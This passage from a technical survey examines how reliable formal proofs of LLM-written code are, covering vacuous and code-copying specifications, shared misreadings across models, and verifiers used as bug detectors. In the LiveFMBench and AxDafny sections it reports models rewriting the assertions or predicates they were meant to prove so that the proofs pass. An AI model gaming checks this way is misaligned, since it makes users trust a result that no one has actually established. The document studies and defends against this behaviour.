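To pass the check, a component must have at least one postcondition, and at least one of its postconditions must refer to something from the specification. The check only reads the program's text, so it needs no solver and takes less than 10 milliseconds per component. It rejects the version of `Max` without a postcondition, but accepts the version that always returns 0.

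The researchers reproduced Li and colleagues' pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and ran it ten times on every problem in three Python benchmarks. The last two rows of the table give shares of the accepted programs.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs generated | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Accepted by Dafny | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted, with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.9% |
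| Accepted, with a reference to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The paper's main figure for LiveCodeBench is 10.6% instead of 10.9% because it leaves out 26 programs that failed to compile to Python or could not run in the test setup.

On HumanEval, 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition. Most of them still worked, because the problems are easy for a model like Claude Opus 4.7. Of all 1,640 programs, 92.6% passed the original tests and 77.4% passed a stricter set.

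The LiveCodeBench results show more clearly that acceptance is weak evidence of correctness. Of the 9,448 accepted programs that the researchers could test, 3,629 (38%) failed. Anyone relying on the 92.2% acceptance rate would have expected far fewer errors.

Programs with a postcondition passed the tests less often than those without one (80% compared with 94% on HumanEval, 60% with 66% on LeetCodeDataset, and 53% with 63% on LiveCodeBench). The model chose when to write a postcondition and may have done so more often for harder problems, so these results don't show that writing one makes the code worse.

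### How far the 1.9% can be trusted

The rule checks only whether a name occurs, so it can reject a program that has a good contract. For example, it would reject `Max` from the first worked example, whose two postconditions fully describe the largest number in a list but state the conditions directly instead of naming a predicate. Vempaty and colleagues acknowledge that such "inline" postconditions can be meaningful. The 1.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how many programs had a useful specification. The 5.3% figure is more informative, because a program without any postcondition can't have a proof that its result is right.

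The prompt also made this outcome more likely, because Vempaty and colleagues copied its sample program word for word from the original paper, and the model reproduced the sample's form. They describe the gap as a defect in how people measure such pipelines, not in the pipelines themselves. They didn't test a prompt that asks for postconditions, so their results don't show how often Claude Opus 4.7 would omit them when asked.

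### When every proof refers to the specification

Vempaty and colleagues built a pipeline, VCG, that enforces the rule. One of its seven agents splits the problem into components, and others write a Dafny specification, an implementation and a proof for each. In an early audit, about 27% of the components that Dafny had accepted failed the rule, although the researchers say they would need the original records to confirm this figure. VCG now applies the rule in its repair loop, so all 18,008 verified components in the study pass it.

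The researchers then used two sets of Rust problems to test whether this was enough. They counted a program as fully verified only if every component had a proof that passed the rule.

| | MBPP-Rust | LeetCode problems from VeriContest |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 208 | 687 |
| Programs generated | 2,080 | 6,870 |
| Fully verified | 1,080 | 1,545 |
| Fully verified, but failed hidden tests | 124 (11.48%) | 229 (14.82%) |

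Unlike most programs from the reproduced pipeline, these had postconditions that referred to a specification, and more than one in ten still failed. A weak specification is the obvious suspect, but a program can also fail its tests for other reasons:

- Each component is right, but the program combines them wrongly.
- The translation from Dafny to Rust introduces an error.
- The code that passes inputs and outputs between the program and the tests contains an error.
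- The expected output of a test is wrong.
- The program runs out of time or memory.

The study doesn't give the number of failures from each cause, so 11.48% and 14.82% are upper limits on the share of fully verified programs that failed because of their specifications.

Passing the tests doesn't show that the specification is right, either. On the VeriContest problems, 1,316 programs were fully verified and passed the hidden tests. Vempaty and colleagues ran the benchmark's complete evaluation on them, which uses Post2Exe to run the postcondition on right and wrong outputs. It also requires a precondition equivalent to the reference, code that passes the benchmark's tests, and a valid proof. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed all four checks.

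The other 781 had working code and a valid proof, so most of them probably failed because of their specifications. A failed check on the precondition is less serious than a postcondition that accepts wrong outputs, and the paper doesn't separate the two. Still, many of these programs appear to have worked because the model was good at writing code, with the proof adding little assurance.

The 535 programs are 7.79% of all attempts. The best rate Xie and colleagues had reported for these problems was GPT-5.5's 5.51%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had reached 1.88% in a single attempt. VCG could make many repairs, so the comparison doesn't show that VCG is better for the same amount of computation.

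### Changing the claim to be proved

A model that can edit the whole file can also get an empty proof by replacing the claim. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report this in *LiveFMBench*, using a benchmark of 630 C programs. Each program contains an assertion, and the model must add the contracts and loop invariants that Frama-C needs to prove it. When prompted directly, the model returns the complete program, so it can alter the code or the assertion.

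To detect this, Xu and colleagues compare the structure of the returned code with the original and check that every original assertion is still there. Between 9% and 73% of the answers failed this check, depending on the model and the set of programs. The table shows the average success rate for a single attempt, before and after excluding these answers. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer.

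| Models | Programs | Before | After | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | From before 2025 | 23.7% | 17.9% | 24% |
| Without reasoning | From 2025 | 4.6% | 3.0% | 35% |
| With reasoning | From before 2025 | 38.1% | 30.8% | 19% |
| With reasoning | From 2025 | 12.4% | 10.2% | 18% |

The paper summarises this as a fall of about 20%, which is a relative figure. The largest fall in the table is about 7 percentage points. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest relative fall, from 3.6% to 0.3% on the newer programs. All the models are open-weight and date from before the end of 2025, so current models may behave differently.

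Not all of the excluded answers were attempts to deceive the prover. In one of the paper's two examples, the model turned a global variable into a macro, a named constant that the compiler substitutes into the code. This breaks the instructions but does not affect what Frama-C proves.

The other example is more suspicious, but less clear than it seems. The original assertion was that every item of an array is 0. The model changed it to say that item i is 1 if i >> 16 is greater than 250, and 0 otherwise. The expression i >> 16 means i divided by 65,536 and rounded down, so an item could be 1 only at position 16,449,536 or later. Because the array has fewer than 100,000 items, the two assertions are equivalent for this program. The model avoided a step of the proof, but it didn't prove anything false.

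The check is still sensible, because a user can't be expected to work out whether each altered assertion is harmless. A safer design keeps the model from altering assertions at all. The tool AutoSpec finds the places in a program where annotations belong and has the model write only those annotations. When Xu and colleagues used it, errors in the assertions were much rarer.

### Tests for empty contracts

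Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, combine several of these safeguards. Their agent receives a Dafny specification and must write the program and its proof. It accepts an answer only if all of the following hold:

- Every precondition and postcondition of the original file is still present.
- The file contains no `assume` statement and no marker that makes Dafny skip a proof or trust outside code.
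- Dafny verifies the file.
- A language model finds no other form of cheating, such as a predicate rewritten so that it is always true.

The last check catches a change that the first one misses. If the model changes the body of `MaxCorrect` to `true`, the line `ensures MaxCorrect(nums, m)` stays the same, so comparing the contracts doesn't reveal the change.

These checks protect a specification that somebody else has supplied, but they do not help if that specification was empty. Breen and colleagues therefore tested the specifications in their benchmark of 250 competition problems. Every specification had a postcondition, and no postcondition was trivially true. They then tried to verify placeholder programs, and Dafny rejected all of them. It also rejected every program that returned a constant or an empty result, a test that was possible for 234 of the problems.

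Checking whether a program with constant output satisfies the specification takes little work and catches some serious mistakes. It would expose the problems with the second version of `Max` and the election theorems in FVAPPS, since always returning 0 satisfies the specification in both cases. But it misses subtler weaknesses. A language model that compared the 250 specifications with the original problems found 14 that needed correction. In one, the program had to choose a set of objects, but an early draft of the specification allowed it to choose the same object twice.

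Breen and colleagues also ran their verified programs on the original tests. Of 127 programs for easy and medium problems, 38 passed, 83 ran out of time and 6 ran out of memory. None returned a wrong answer, although some might have done so with more time. The specifications didn't limit running time, and the agent often chose a slow method that was easier to prove correct. Some of the failures in VCG may also be due to slow programs rather than wrong answers. These results also suggest that proofs are much more informative when people have reviewed the specifications.

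### How often models write vacuous contracts

Vacuous contracts are much less common in systems that prompt the model for a contract than in the reproduced Dafny pipeline. Wang, Jiang and colleagues collected 7,081 Rust programs that Verus had accepted, with contracts written by five models. They then used Verus to try to prove that each precondition was always false or that each postcondition was always true. Verus proved one of these for 104 programs, or 1.5%. In at least 17 of them, the benchmark's own reference contract had the same defect.

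*Re:Form* (2025) found a similar pattern in 115 failed attempts by a small model trained to write Dafny. Sixty of the specifications were weak, 51 could not be verified, and only 4 were trivial.

The way a system uses a model can greatly affect how often the resulting postconditions are trivial. Wang, Jiang and colleagues tested two systems with GPT-4o and found postconditions that were always true in 12.6% of the contracts from AutoVerus and 0.4% of those from StarVerus. AutoVerus was designed to write proofs for contracts that people supply, and the researchers had adapted it to write the contracts as well. The difference supports the view that the prompt was more responsible than the model for the 94.7% of programs without postconditions.

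A low rate of vacuous contracts is little evidence that the rest are adequate. Only 42.3% of the 7,081 accepted programs passed all the researchers' checks, which also covered sample inputs and outputs and a comparison with the reference contract. Many of the others may be fine, because the only evidence against over half of the flagged programs was a failed proof. The vacuity check can also miss contracts that every program meets, such as one whose precondition and postcondition are both n ≥ 0, where n is an input that the program can't change. The check doesn't flag this contract because Verus can't prove that n ≥ 0 is always true.

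## Specifications that repeat the program's mistake

A specification can allow exactly one result for every input and still be useless, because the result may be the one a faulty program returns. Suppose a user wants the number of cells in a diamond on a square grid. A diamond of order 1 is a single cell, and each higher order adds all the cells that share a side with the previous diamond. The right formula is 2n(n − 1) + 1, which gives 1, 5, 13 and so on. A model miscounts the orders and writes this C function with an ACSL contract:

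```
/*@ requires 1 <= n <= 100;
    assigns \nothing;
    ensures \result == 2*n*(n+1) + 1; */
int cells(int n) { return 2*n*(n+1) + 1; }
```

The postcondition is the program's own formula, so the verifier has almost nothing to prove. For n = 1, the function returns 5 instead of 1.

This contract rejects every output except the program's, so it is neither vacuous nor weak, and it would score 100% in a strength test that used altered versions of the program. Checking it against a single correct output exposes the error, since it rejects 1, the correct output for n = 1. But someone who has only a plain-language request may not have any correct outputs to check.

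A specification can repeat the program's mistake because the model read faulty code and described what it does, or because the model misread the requirement and wrote both the program and the specification accordingly. For example, a model that misinterprets "remove the duplicates" may write a program and a postcondition that agree with each other.

### Why a specification taken from the code proves nothing

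A proof of correctness compares a program with an independent statement of what it should do. If a tool infers that statement from the program, the proof will probably succeed, but it doesn't show whether the program does what the user wanted. Furia and Meyer (2009) call this circularity the "Assertion Inference Paradox" in *Inferring Loop Invariants using Postconditions*.

Furia and Meyer accept that inferred specifications can help document old software, and that a programmer who reads one may notice that it isn't what they intended. For proofs, however, they infer only loop invariants and take the postcondition as given. This is safe because an invariant is just a step in the proof, and a wrong one makes the proof fail.

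Models tend to follow the code even when they are also given the requirement, so adding the requirement doesn't solve the problem. Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured this with tests, each a small specification for one input. They collected faulty programs that models had written for three Python benchmarks, then had five models write tests for them. The tests caught about 14% of the faults when the model wrote them in a simulated chat where it had just produced the faulty program, compared with 25% when it saw only the task description.

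In a separate comparison, adding the code to the description lowered the detection rate by 13 percentage points on average. Once the code was in the prompt, including the description changed the rate by only 2 points. Asking the models to reason step by step didn't help.

The tests written from the description alone caught the most faults, although they often triggered fewer. This suggests that models that had seen the code often found an input that triggered the fault, but recorded a wrong output as the expected one. The researchers excluded faults that more than half of the benchmark's own tests triggered, so the rates of triggering and catching faults would probably be higher for typical faults.

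Common ways of grading generated tests can hide this problem. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) points out that researchers often check whether the tests pass and how much of the changed code they run. A test that expects the faulty output does well on both.

### An experiment with 903 wrong programs

Wang, Chen and colleagues studied the same issue with formal specifications. They took 500 problems from CodeContests, a collection of programming-contest problems with right and wrong solutions by human contestants. For each problem they chose one right program and up to two wrong ones, which gave 500 right and 903 wrong programs. The wrong programs all failed by returning a wrong answer rather than by crashing or running out of time.

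Contest programs read text and print text, which is awkward to specify in ACSL. The researchers therefore used scripts and GPT-5.4-mini to turn each program into a function with arguments and a return value, and ran tests to check that its results hadn't changed. The programs average 33 lines, and about a third contain nested loops.

GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro wrote the specifications, with their "thinking" mode switched off. Frama-C then tried to prove each program, with a 30-second time limit. Anything less than a complete proof counted as a failure.

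The researchers first used only the 500 correct programs and varied what the model could read. The table shows how many Frama-C verified.

| What the model read | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement and function header | 52 (10.4%) | 41 (8.2%) | 46 (9.2%) |
| Requirement and code | 126 (25.2%) | 73 (14.6%) | 78 (15.6%) |
| Code only | 183 (36.6%) | 74 (14.8%) | 84 (16.8%) |

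Without the code, a model can't write the loop invariants that a proof needs. This matters most for complex programs. Models did best when given only the code, but even then Frama-C verified about 61% of the specifications for programs without loops, 18% for those with single loops and 5% for those with nested loops.

It is more surprising that adding the requirement to the code made verification less likely, especially for GPT-5.5. The diamond problem, which comes from this benchmark, illustrates one reason. When GPT-5.5 saw the requirement, it defined the number of cells step by step, as the requirement does:

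c(1) = 1, c(n) = c(n − 1) + 4(n − 1) for n ≥ 2.

This definition is right, but proving that it always equals 2n(n − 1) + 1 takes induction, and Frama-C couldn't complete the proof automatically. When the model was given only the code, it copied the formula into the postcondition, and the proof succeeded at once. This specification also allowed n from 0 to 32,768, while the one based on the requirement allowed only 1 to 100. The largest n for which the result fits in a 32-bit integer is 32,768, so the model apparently derived the limit from the code.

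The copied formula was correct because the program was. If the program had contained n + 1 instead of n − 1, copying it would have produced the incorrect contract at the start of this section. The higher pass rate for code alone therefore doesn't show that those specifications were better.

### Sorting specifications by running them

In the main experiment, the models received the requirement and one of the 903 wrong programs, with no hint that the code was faulty. A faithful specification should make the proof fail, but the proof can also fail because the specification is wrong or the solver reaches no answer.

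To distinguish these cases, Wang and colleagues used E-ACSL, a Frama-C tool that checks a contract while the program runs and stops the program if it violates the contract. They ran each program on up to 40 contest tests, starting with the ones it failed, and calculated two rates:

- The wrong-accept rate is the share of wrong results that the contract let through.
- The right-abort rate is the share of right results for which the contract stopped the program.

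These rates and the proof's outcome determine the specification's class. The paper uses "correct" for the class labeled "faithful" in the table.

| Class | Proof | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | Fails | Wrong-accept rate below 60% |
| Wrong | Fails | Wrong-accept rate of 60% or more |
| Weak | Succeeds | Wrong-accept rate of 60% or more, and right-abort rate of at most 10% |
| Misled | Succeeds | Wrong-accept rate below 60%, or right-abort rate above 10% |
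| Other | Either | Too few tests ran, too many timed out, or a rate was undefined |

The models produced the following specifications for the 903 wrong programs:

| Class | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 235 (26.0%) | 222 (24.6%) | 219 (24.3%) |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Other | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Not valid ACSL | 176 | 413 | 390 |

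Only about a quarter of the wrong programs received a faithful specification, whichever model wrote it. GPT-5.5 wrote 237 more valid specifications than GPT-5.4-mini, but only 13 more faithful ones. Some of the 303 specifications in the "other" class may also be faithful, because GPT-5.5 tends to define helper functions and axioms that E-ACSL can't always check.

Frama-C accepted a wrong program whenever the specification was misled or weak. This happened 33 times with GPT-5.5, 83 times with GPT-5.4-mini and 69 times with DeepSeek-v4-pro. Misled specifications outnumbered weak ones for all three models, and by 27 to 6 for GPT-5.5. If these counts are right, a check that looks only for missing conditions would overlook most of the GPT-5.5 cases.

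The classes are approximate. A specification can count as faithful even if it accepts more than half of the wrong results. The rule for this class also ignores the right-abort rate, so a specification that rejected everything would qualify. But when the researchers classified 150 specifications by hand, they judged 41 to be faithful, while the automatic rule classified only 29 that way, so the figure of one quarter is not obviously too high.

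The rule that separates misled specifications from weak ones is harder to defend. Once Frama-C has proved that a program meets its contract, running the program shouldn't violate that contract, except perhaps when a test input breaks the precondition. A specification that exactly describes a faulty program would therefore allow all of its wrong results, and the rule would class it as weak instead of misled. The hand classification is better evidence, and it found 48 misled and 27 weak specifications among the 150, and 19 misled and 6 weak among the 50 by GPT-5.5.

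Most of the wrong programs that passed were simple. GPT-5.4-mini's specifications let through 29 of the 72 wrong programs without branches or loops, but only 4 of the 307 with nested loops. A short formula is easy to copy into a postcondition, but a program with nested loops is hard to verify against any specification.

### Repair can move the specification towards the code

If the program is wrong, a repair loop that runs until the proof succeeds rewards the model for changing a faithful specification to match the error. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this with a method called RULER. The model first works out the precondition and postcondition from the requirement alone. It is then given the code, writes the full specification and revises it for up to three rounds. After each round, a language model judges whether the specification needs more work, and it can stop the process even if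 the proof has failed.

The table gives the number of right programs that Frama-C verified and the number of wrong programs that received a faithful specification.

| Programs and method | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs, single prompt | 126 | 73 | 78 |
| Right programs, two stages | 110 | 66 | 72 |
| Right programs, two stages and repair | 166 | 88 | 110 |
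| Wrong programs, single prompt | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong programs, two stages | 256 | 220 | 204 |
| Wrong programs, two stages and repair | 251 | 291 | 257 |

Starting from the requirement made little difference by itself. Repair helped all three models with correct programs, where the verifier's errors usually point towards a better specification. With incorrect programs, it helped GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro but not GPT-5.5. Repair increased GPT-5.5's valid specifications from 727 to 846 but slightly reduced the number of faithful ones.

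GPT-5.5 had the most faithful specifications after the first round of repair but lost some of this gain in later rounds. Wrong, misled and weak specifications didn't become consistently rarer for any of the models. The researchers conclude that the models couldn't detect when a specification already matched the requirement and needed no further changes.

AutoSpec, the tool that inserts annotations at fixed places in the code, did no better than a single prompt. It produced faithful specifications for 19% to 25% of the wrong programs.

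### What a pass is worth

A user who sees a successful proof wants to know how likely it is that the program is wrong anyway. Wang and colleagues don't calculate this, but their results from the single prompt make it possible. Let f be the share of wrong programs before verification, w the share of wrong programs that pass and r the share of right programs that pass. By Bayes' rule, the share of wrong programs among those that pass is

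f·w / (f·w + (1 − f)·r).

For GPT-5.5, w is 33/903 (3.7%) and r is 126/500 (25.2%). If half of all programs are wrong, the result is 0.037 / (0.037 + 0.252), or about 13%.

| | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-v4-pro | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs that pass | 126 of 500 | 78 of 500 | 73 of 500 |
| Wrong programs that pass | 33 of 903 | 69 of 903 | 83 of 903 |
| Wrong share of passing programs, if half of all programs are wrong | 13% | 33% | 39% |
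| Wrong share of passing programs, if one in ten is wrong | 1.6% | 5.2% | 6.5% |

Passing a check against a specification written by GPT-5.5 is therefore useful evidence that a program is correct, though far weaker than the word "verified" suggests. Passing with a GPT-5.4-mini specification is much weaker evidence, since it lowers the chance that the program is wrong only from 50% to 39%. The chance that a passing program is wrong also depends on the share of programs that were wrong before the check. If that share is only one in ten, few of the programs that pass are wrong, even with GPT-5.4-mini specifications.

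Program complexity makes little difference to this calculation for GPT-5.5. When half of all programs are wrong, 16% of the passing programs without branches or loops are wrong, compared with 11% of those with only branches and 13% of those with single loops. None of the wrong programs with nested loops passed, but only 5 of the 172 correct ones did.

A failed proof is only weak evidence that a program is wrong. With GPT-5.5's specifications, Frama-C failed to verify 870 of the 903 wrong programs, but also 374 of the 500 correct ones. At these rates, if half of all programs are wrong, about 56% of those that fail verification are wrong, only slightly more than the 50% among all programs.

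These figures may not apply to code written by models. The contestants' mistakes were unrelated to how GPT-5.5 reads a problem. When a model writes both a program and its specification, both may contain the same misreading, so more wrong programs could pass verification. Correct programs written by models might also be easier or harder to verify than the contestants'.

### Checking programs in plain language

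A formal specification isn't the only way to compare a program with a requirement. Bouras, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *HoarePrompt*, describe a system that uses Hoare triples but writes the conditions in English. For instance, if x is a full name and the program keeps only the part before the first space, then x is a first name. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the requirement and describes the valid inputs.
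2. It goes through the code one block at a time and describes what is true after each block.
3. For a loop, it works through the first three passes and then generalises to the whole loop.
4. It adds these descriptions to the code as comments, and a final prompt asks whether the program meets the requirement.

In one example, a program is meant to find the largest product of any run of neighbouring items in a list. An indentation error makes it update the best result only once, after the loop ends, so it considers only runs that end with the last item. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B detected the error in 15% of attempts when given the plain code and in 85% when also given the descriptions.

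These descriptions come from the code, as a misled specification does, but HoarePrompt compares them with the requirement instead of treating them as the goal. Furia and Meyer suggest that a programmer could do much the same with an inferred specification.

Wang and colleagues adapted HoarePrompt to C and tested it on 557 of their programs, 200 correct and 357 incorrect. They compared the results using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct programs accepted and the share of incorrect programs rejected. Random guessing gives 0.5. The last row of the table isn't in the paper but can be calculated from the numbers of programs that passed.

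| Method | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoarePrompt without step 3 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| HoarePrompt with step 3 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Formal specifications, published score | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Formal specifications, plain pass or fail | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

Working through the loops one pass at a time had helped the older models that Bouras and colleagues tested, but here it worsened the results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-v4-pro and used several times as much text.

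The published scores for formal specifications are far below chance because of how the paper scores them. It describes the scoring in two ways. The methods section counts a program as accepted if Frama-C verifies it and as rejected otherwise. The results section instead uses the classes from the test runs, and the published numbers match this version. Under this version, a wrong program counts as correctly rejected only if its specification was faithful. GPT-5.5 therefore gets credit for 235 of the 903 wrong programs, although Frama-C failed to verify 870 of them.

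Distinguishing these cases is useful because a rejection for the wrong reason doesn't help anyone find the error. But HoarePrompt was held to a looser standard, since its rejections counted whatever the reason. The published rates for formal specifications also cover all 1,403 programs, while those for HoarePrompt come from the 557.

With plain pass or fail, GPT-5.5 scores (126/500 + 870/903) / 2, or about 0.61, on the full benchmark. This is better than chance but far behind HoarePrompt, mainly because three quarters of the correct programs fail.

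The programs HoarePrompt accepted were also more likely to be correct. With GPT-5.5, it accepted 175 of the 200 correct programs and 23 of the 357 wrong ones. If half of all programs were wrong, about 7% of the accepted ones would be wrong, compared with 13% for the formal method. The samples differ, so the size of the gap is uncertain, but a formal proof clearly isn't safer evidence than HoarePrompt's acceptance if nobody has checked the specification.

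Plain-language judgements leave no proof that anyone can check, and their quality varies widely. In *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026), a model that judged programs just by reading them and their specifications accepted only 2 of 103 wrong programs but rejected 56 of 103 correct ones.

A model that judges a program can also follow the code instead of the requirement. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, give the example of a coin game in which Alice moves first and should win. The program outputs Bob as the winner, and a model that reads the code judges this correct. Their system hides the code from the model, runs the program on several inputs, and asks the model whether each output fits the requirement. This exposes the error in the coin game. The system did better than HoarePrompt on both sets of problems with all three mid-size models they tested,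 although they chose its acceptance threshold after comparing several on the same data.

### When one misreading produces both the code and the specification

Hiding the code doesn't help if the model misreads the requirement. Sion and April (2026) explain this problem for tests in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, and it also applies to contracts. Suppose a model reads the requirement R as R′, then writes both the program and its tests to match R′. The program passes the tests, but neither the program nor the tests match R. Running more tests of the same kind won't reveal the misreading.

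*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found this problem in programs for engineering calculations. In 71 of the failed submissions it examined (28.5%), the program and the model's own reference calculations shared an unchecked assumption or an error. In one task about how metal hardens under load, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a material parameter in both the program and the expected results, so the program passed all of the model's own tests but failed four of the five benchmark checks.

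*When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) studied training loops in which a model writes tasks and gets the answers by running code. When the same model also wrote the code, the code contained the misreading under study in all 1,302 tasks the researchers audited, so running it gave reliable answers to the wrong question.

How often a model's tests miss its own errors varies greatly. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had four models write test suites from the request alone, then ran each suite on a correct human-written program and, where available, on the model's own wrong programs for the same request.

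| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suites that passed the correct human program | 56% | 30% | 36% | 42% |
| Suites that failed the model's wrong programs | 13% | 51% | 69% | 84% |
| Repositories with a wrong program by the model | 7 | 10 | 8 | 20 |

The suites by Fable 5 accepted the human program more often than the other suites did, but they rarely caught the model's own mistakes. This is consistent with a capable model making few careless errors, so that most of its remaining errors come from misreading the request. But the samples are too small to confirm this. The 95% interval for the 13% figure runs from 1% to 29%.

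Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Accepted but Wrong*, report a result that seems to conflict with this. Models repaired programs after a software update and wrote tests for the repairs. A model's tests were no worse at catching its own wrong repairs than other models' tests were, and the test writer's ability seemed to matter more. But the models chose only the test inputs. The expected outputs came from running the old program on the old software, so a misreading couldn't affect them. The comparison also covered only 21 tasks, and the researchers made it after seeing the results. The finding suggests that a model can find good inputs for testing its own code, which is a different skill from knowing the right output.

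A fresh conversation or a different model might provide the missing independence. Sion and April found that tests from a model in a fresh conversation caught more of 46 deliberately inserted faults than tests from the model that wrote the program. Using a model from another company did not improve the result further. The original programs were correct, so the experiment showed that the first model's tests were incomplete, but not whether a fresh conversation corrects a shared misreading.

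Studies suggest that different models often make the same mistakes when writing programs. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 problems and combined their programs by majority vote. With five programs per vote, the share of problems solved rose from 88% to 91%, less than half the gain they would have expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, the gain was less than 30% of the expected gain.

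In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026), coding agents wrote 48 programs in three languages from the same description of a missile-defence system. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. Of the 210 pairs of these programs, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs, often even though different agents had written the two programs.

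Most of these failures came from one mistake in geometry. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, even though a smaller circle is sometimes enough. The points (0, 0), (4, 0) and (2, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 2, but the circle through all three has a radius of 2.5. For an allowed radius of 2.2, the faulty programs would give the wrong answer. If another model made the same mistake in the postcondition, a verifier could prove these programs correct.

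## Verifiers as detectors of wrong LLM-written code

A verifier can serve as a detector of wrong code, accepting some programs and flagging others as possibly wrong. Each verdict has one of four outcomes:

| | Accepted | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Right program | Correct acceptance | False alarm |
| Wrong program | Miss | Detection |

The detection rate is the share of wrong programs that the checker flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker that flags every program detects all the wrong ones.

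### What causes misses and false alarms

A verifier flags a program unless it finds a proof, while a testing tool accepts a program unless it finds an input that violates the specification. They therefore treat undecided cases in opposite ways, and they make different mistakes:

| | Causes of misses | Causes of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | A weak, vacuous, wrong or misled specification | An over-strict, wrong or misled specification, or a proof that the verifier cannot find |
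| Random testing | The same faults in the specification, or an error that the chosen inputs don't trigger | An over-strict, wrong or misled specification |

If the verifier works properly and the program contains no unproved assumptions, a wrong program can pass verification only if its specification is bad. This is why *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* treats a successful proof as reliable evidence and a failed proof attempt as ambiguous. In random testing, a counterexample is the reliable result because it shows for certain that the program violates the specification.

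The verifier missed the constant program for the election problem because the theorems were weak. But Wang and colleagues found that when models wrote specifications for faulty C programs, misled specifications caused more misses than weak ones.

A checker can also flag a wrong program for a reason unrelated to its actual error. If the specification is too strict, the reported violation may concern behaviour that the user would accept, but it still counts as a detection.

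### Testing Lean theorems on random inputs

*Hallucination Detection on FVAPPS*, the informal research notes from early 2025, describes an early attempt to measure detection. The author had GPT-4o and DeepSeek v3 solve problems from the FVAPPS benchmark and kept the programs that compiled but failed the unit tests. A Lean tool called `plausible` then tested these programs against the benchmark's theorems on random inputs, without using the unit tests or trying to prove the theorems.

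| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 391 | 783 |
| Programs that compiled but failed the unit tests | 60 | 65 |
| Wrong programs tested against the theorems | 60 | 58 |
| Flagged | 37 (62%) | 29 (50%) |

The author stopped each run early because of the cost or the running time. Both models are now old.

The problems were also relatively easy. They came from a subset of FVAPPS that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already solved, so the detection rates may not apply to harder code. Postconditions written by models caught only 12% of real bugs from Defects4J, a collection of Java bugs.

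The notes give no false-alarm rate because the author tested only programs that had failed the unit tests. How the subset was chosen provides a partial check, since `plausible` had found no counterexample in Claude's solutions, but a different correct program might still violate the theorems.

### A catch, a miss and a lucky flag

In the road-repair problem, a company has to lay n units of asphalt and can lay one unit a day. The weather alternates between g good days and b bad days, starting with the good ones. The company must lay at least half the units on good days, and the program must return the smallest number of days the job can take.

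GPT-4o's program works out the number of good days needed, h = ⌈n/2⌉, and then calculates

days = ⌊h/g⌋ × (g + b) + (h mod g).

It returns this number or n, whichever is larger. If h is a multiple of g, the formula adds a final spell of bad weather after the last good day the company needs. For n = g = b = 1, it returns 2, although the job takes one day.

One of the four theorems requires the answer to be 1 whenever the road has length 1 and the good and bad spells are equally long. `Plausible` found the violation at a spell length of 1. This was the only input that could have exposed the error, because the program satisfies this theorem for all longer spells and the other three theorems for every input.

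The notes then present a corrected program by Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is also wrong. It counts every spell of good weather in full, even if the company needs only part of the last one. For n = 5, g = 2 and b = 10, it returns 14, but the company needs only three good days (days 1, 2 and 13) and can finish on day 13. GPT-4o's original program gets this case right. The new program satisfies all four theorems, so the checker would miss the error.

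The notes report that verification missed an error in DeepSeek v3's program for the longest uncommon subsequence. The program returns 3 instead of −1 for ["aaa", "aaa", "aa"]. The only theorem that requires an exact answer covers lists with a single string, but the task allows only lists of 2 to 50 strings. A theorem requiring −1 for two identical strings would have caught the error, because the program returns 1 for ["a", "a"].

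The third example involves a walk on a grid from (0, 0) to (n, m) in exactly k moves, each to one of the eight neighbouring points. The program must return the largest possible number of diagonal moves. GPT-4o's program returns 3 instead of 6 when (n, m) is (4, 3) and k is 7.

`Plausible` flagged this program for violating a symmetry theorem, which requires the answer to stay the same when a coordinate changes sign. For two moves, the program returned 0 for (−1, 1) and 1 for (1, 1). But the task allows only positive coordinates, so the theorem is too strict. It would also falsely flag a correct program that returned −1 for negative coordinates.

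By luck, this counterexample also contains a real error. No walk of two moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1) includes a diagonal, so the right answer for (1, 1) is 0. The violated theorem shows only that the two results differ, so a person would still have to work out which is wrong. Another theorem for this problem can never flag anything, because it requires the result to have the same parity as either d or d − 1, where d is the larger of the coordinates' absolute values, and every whole number meets that requirement.

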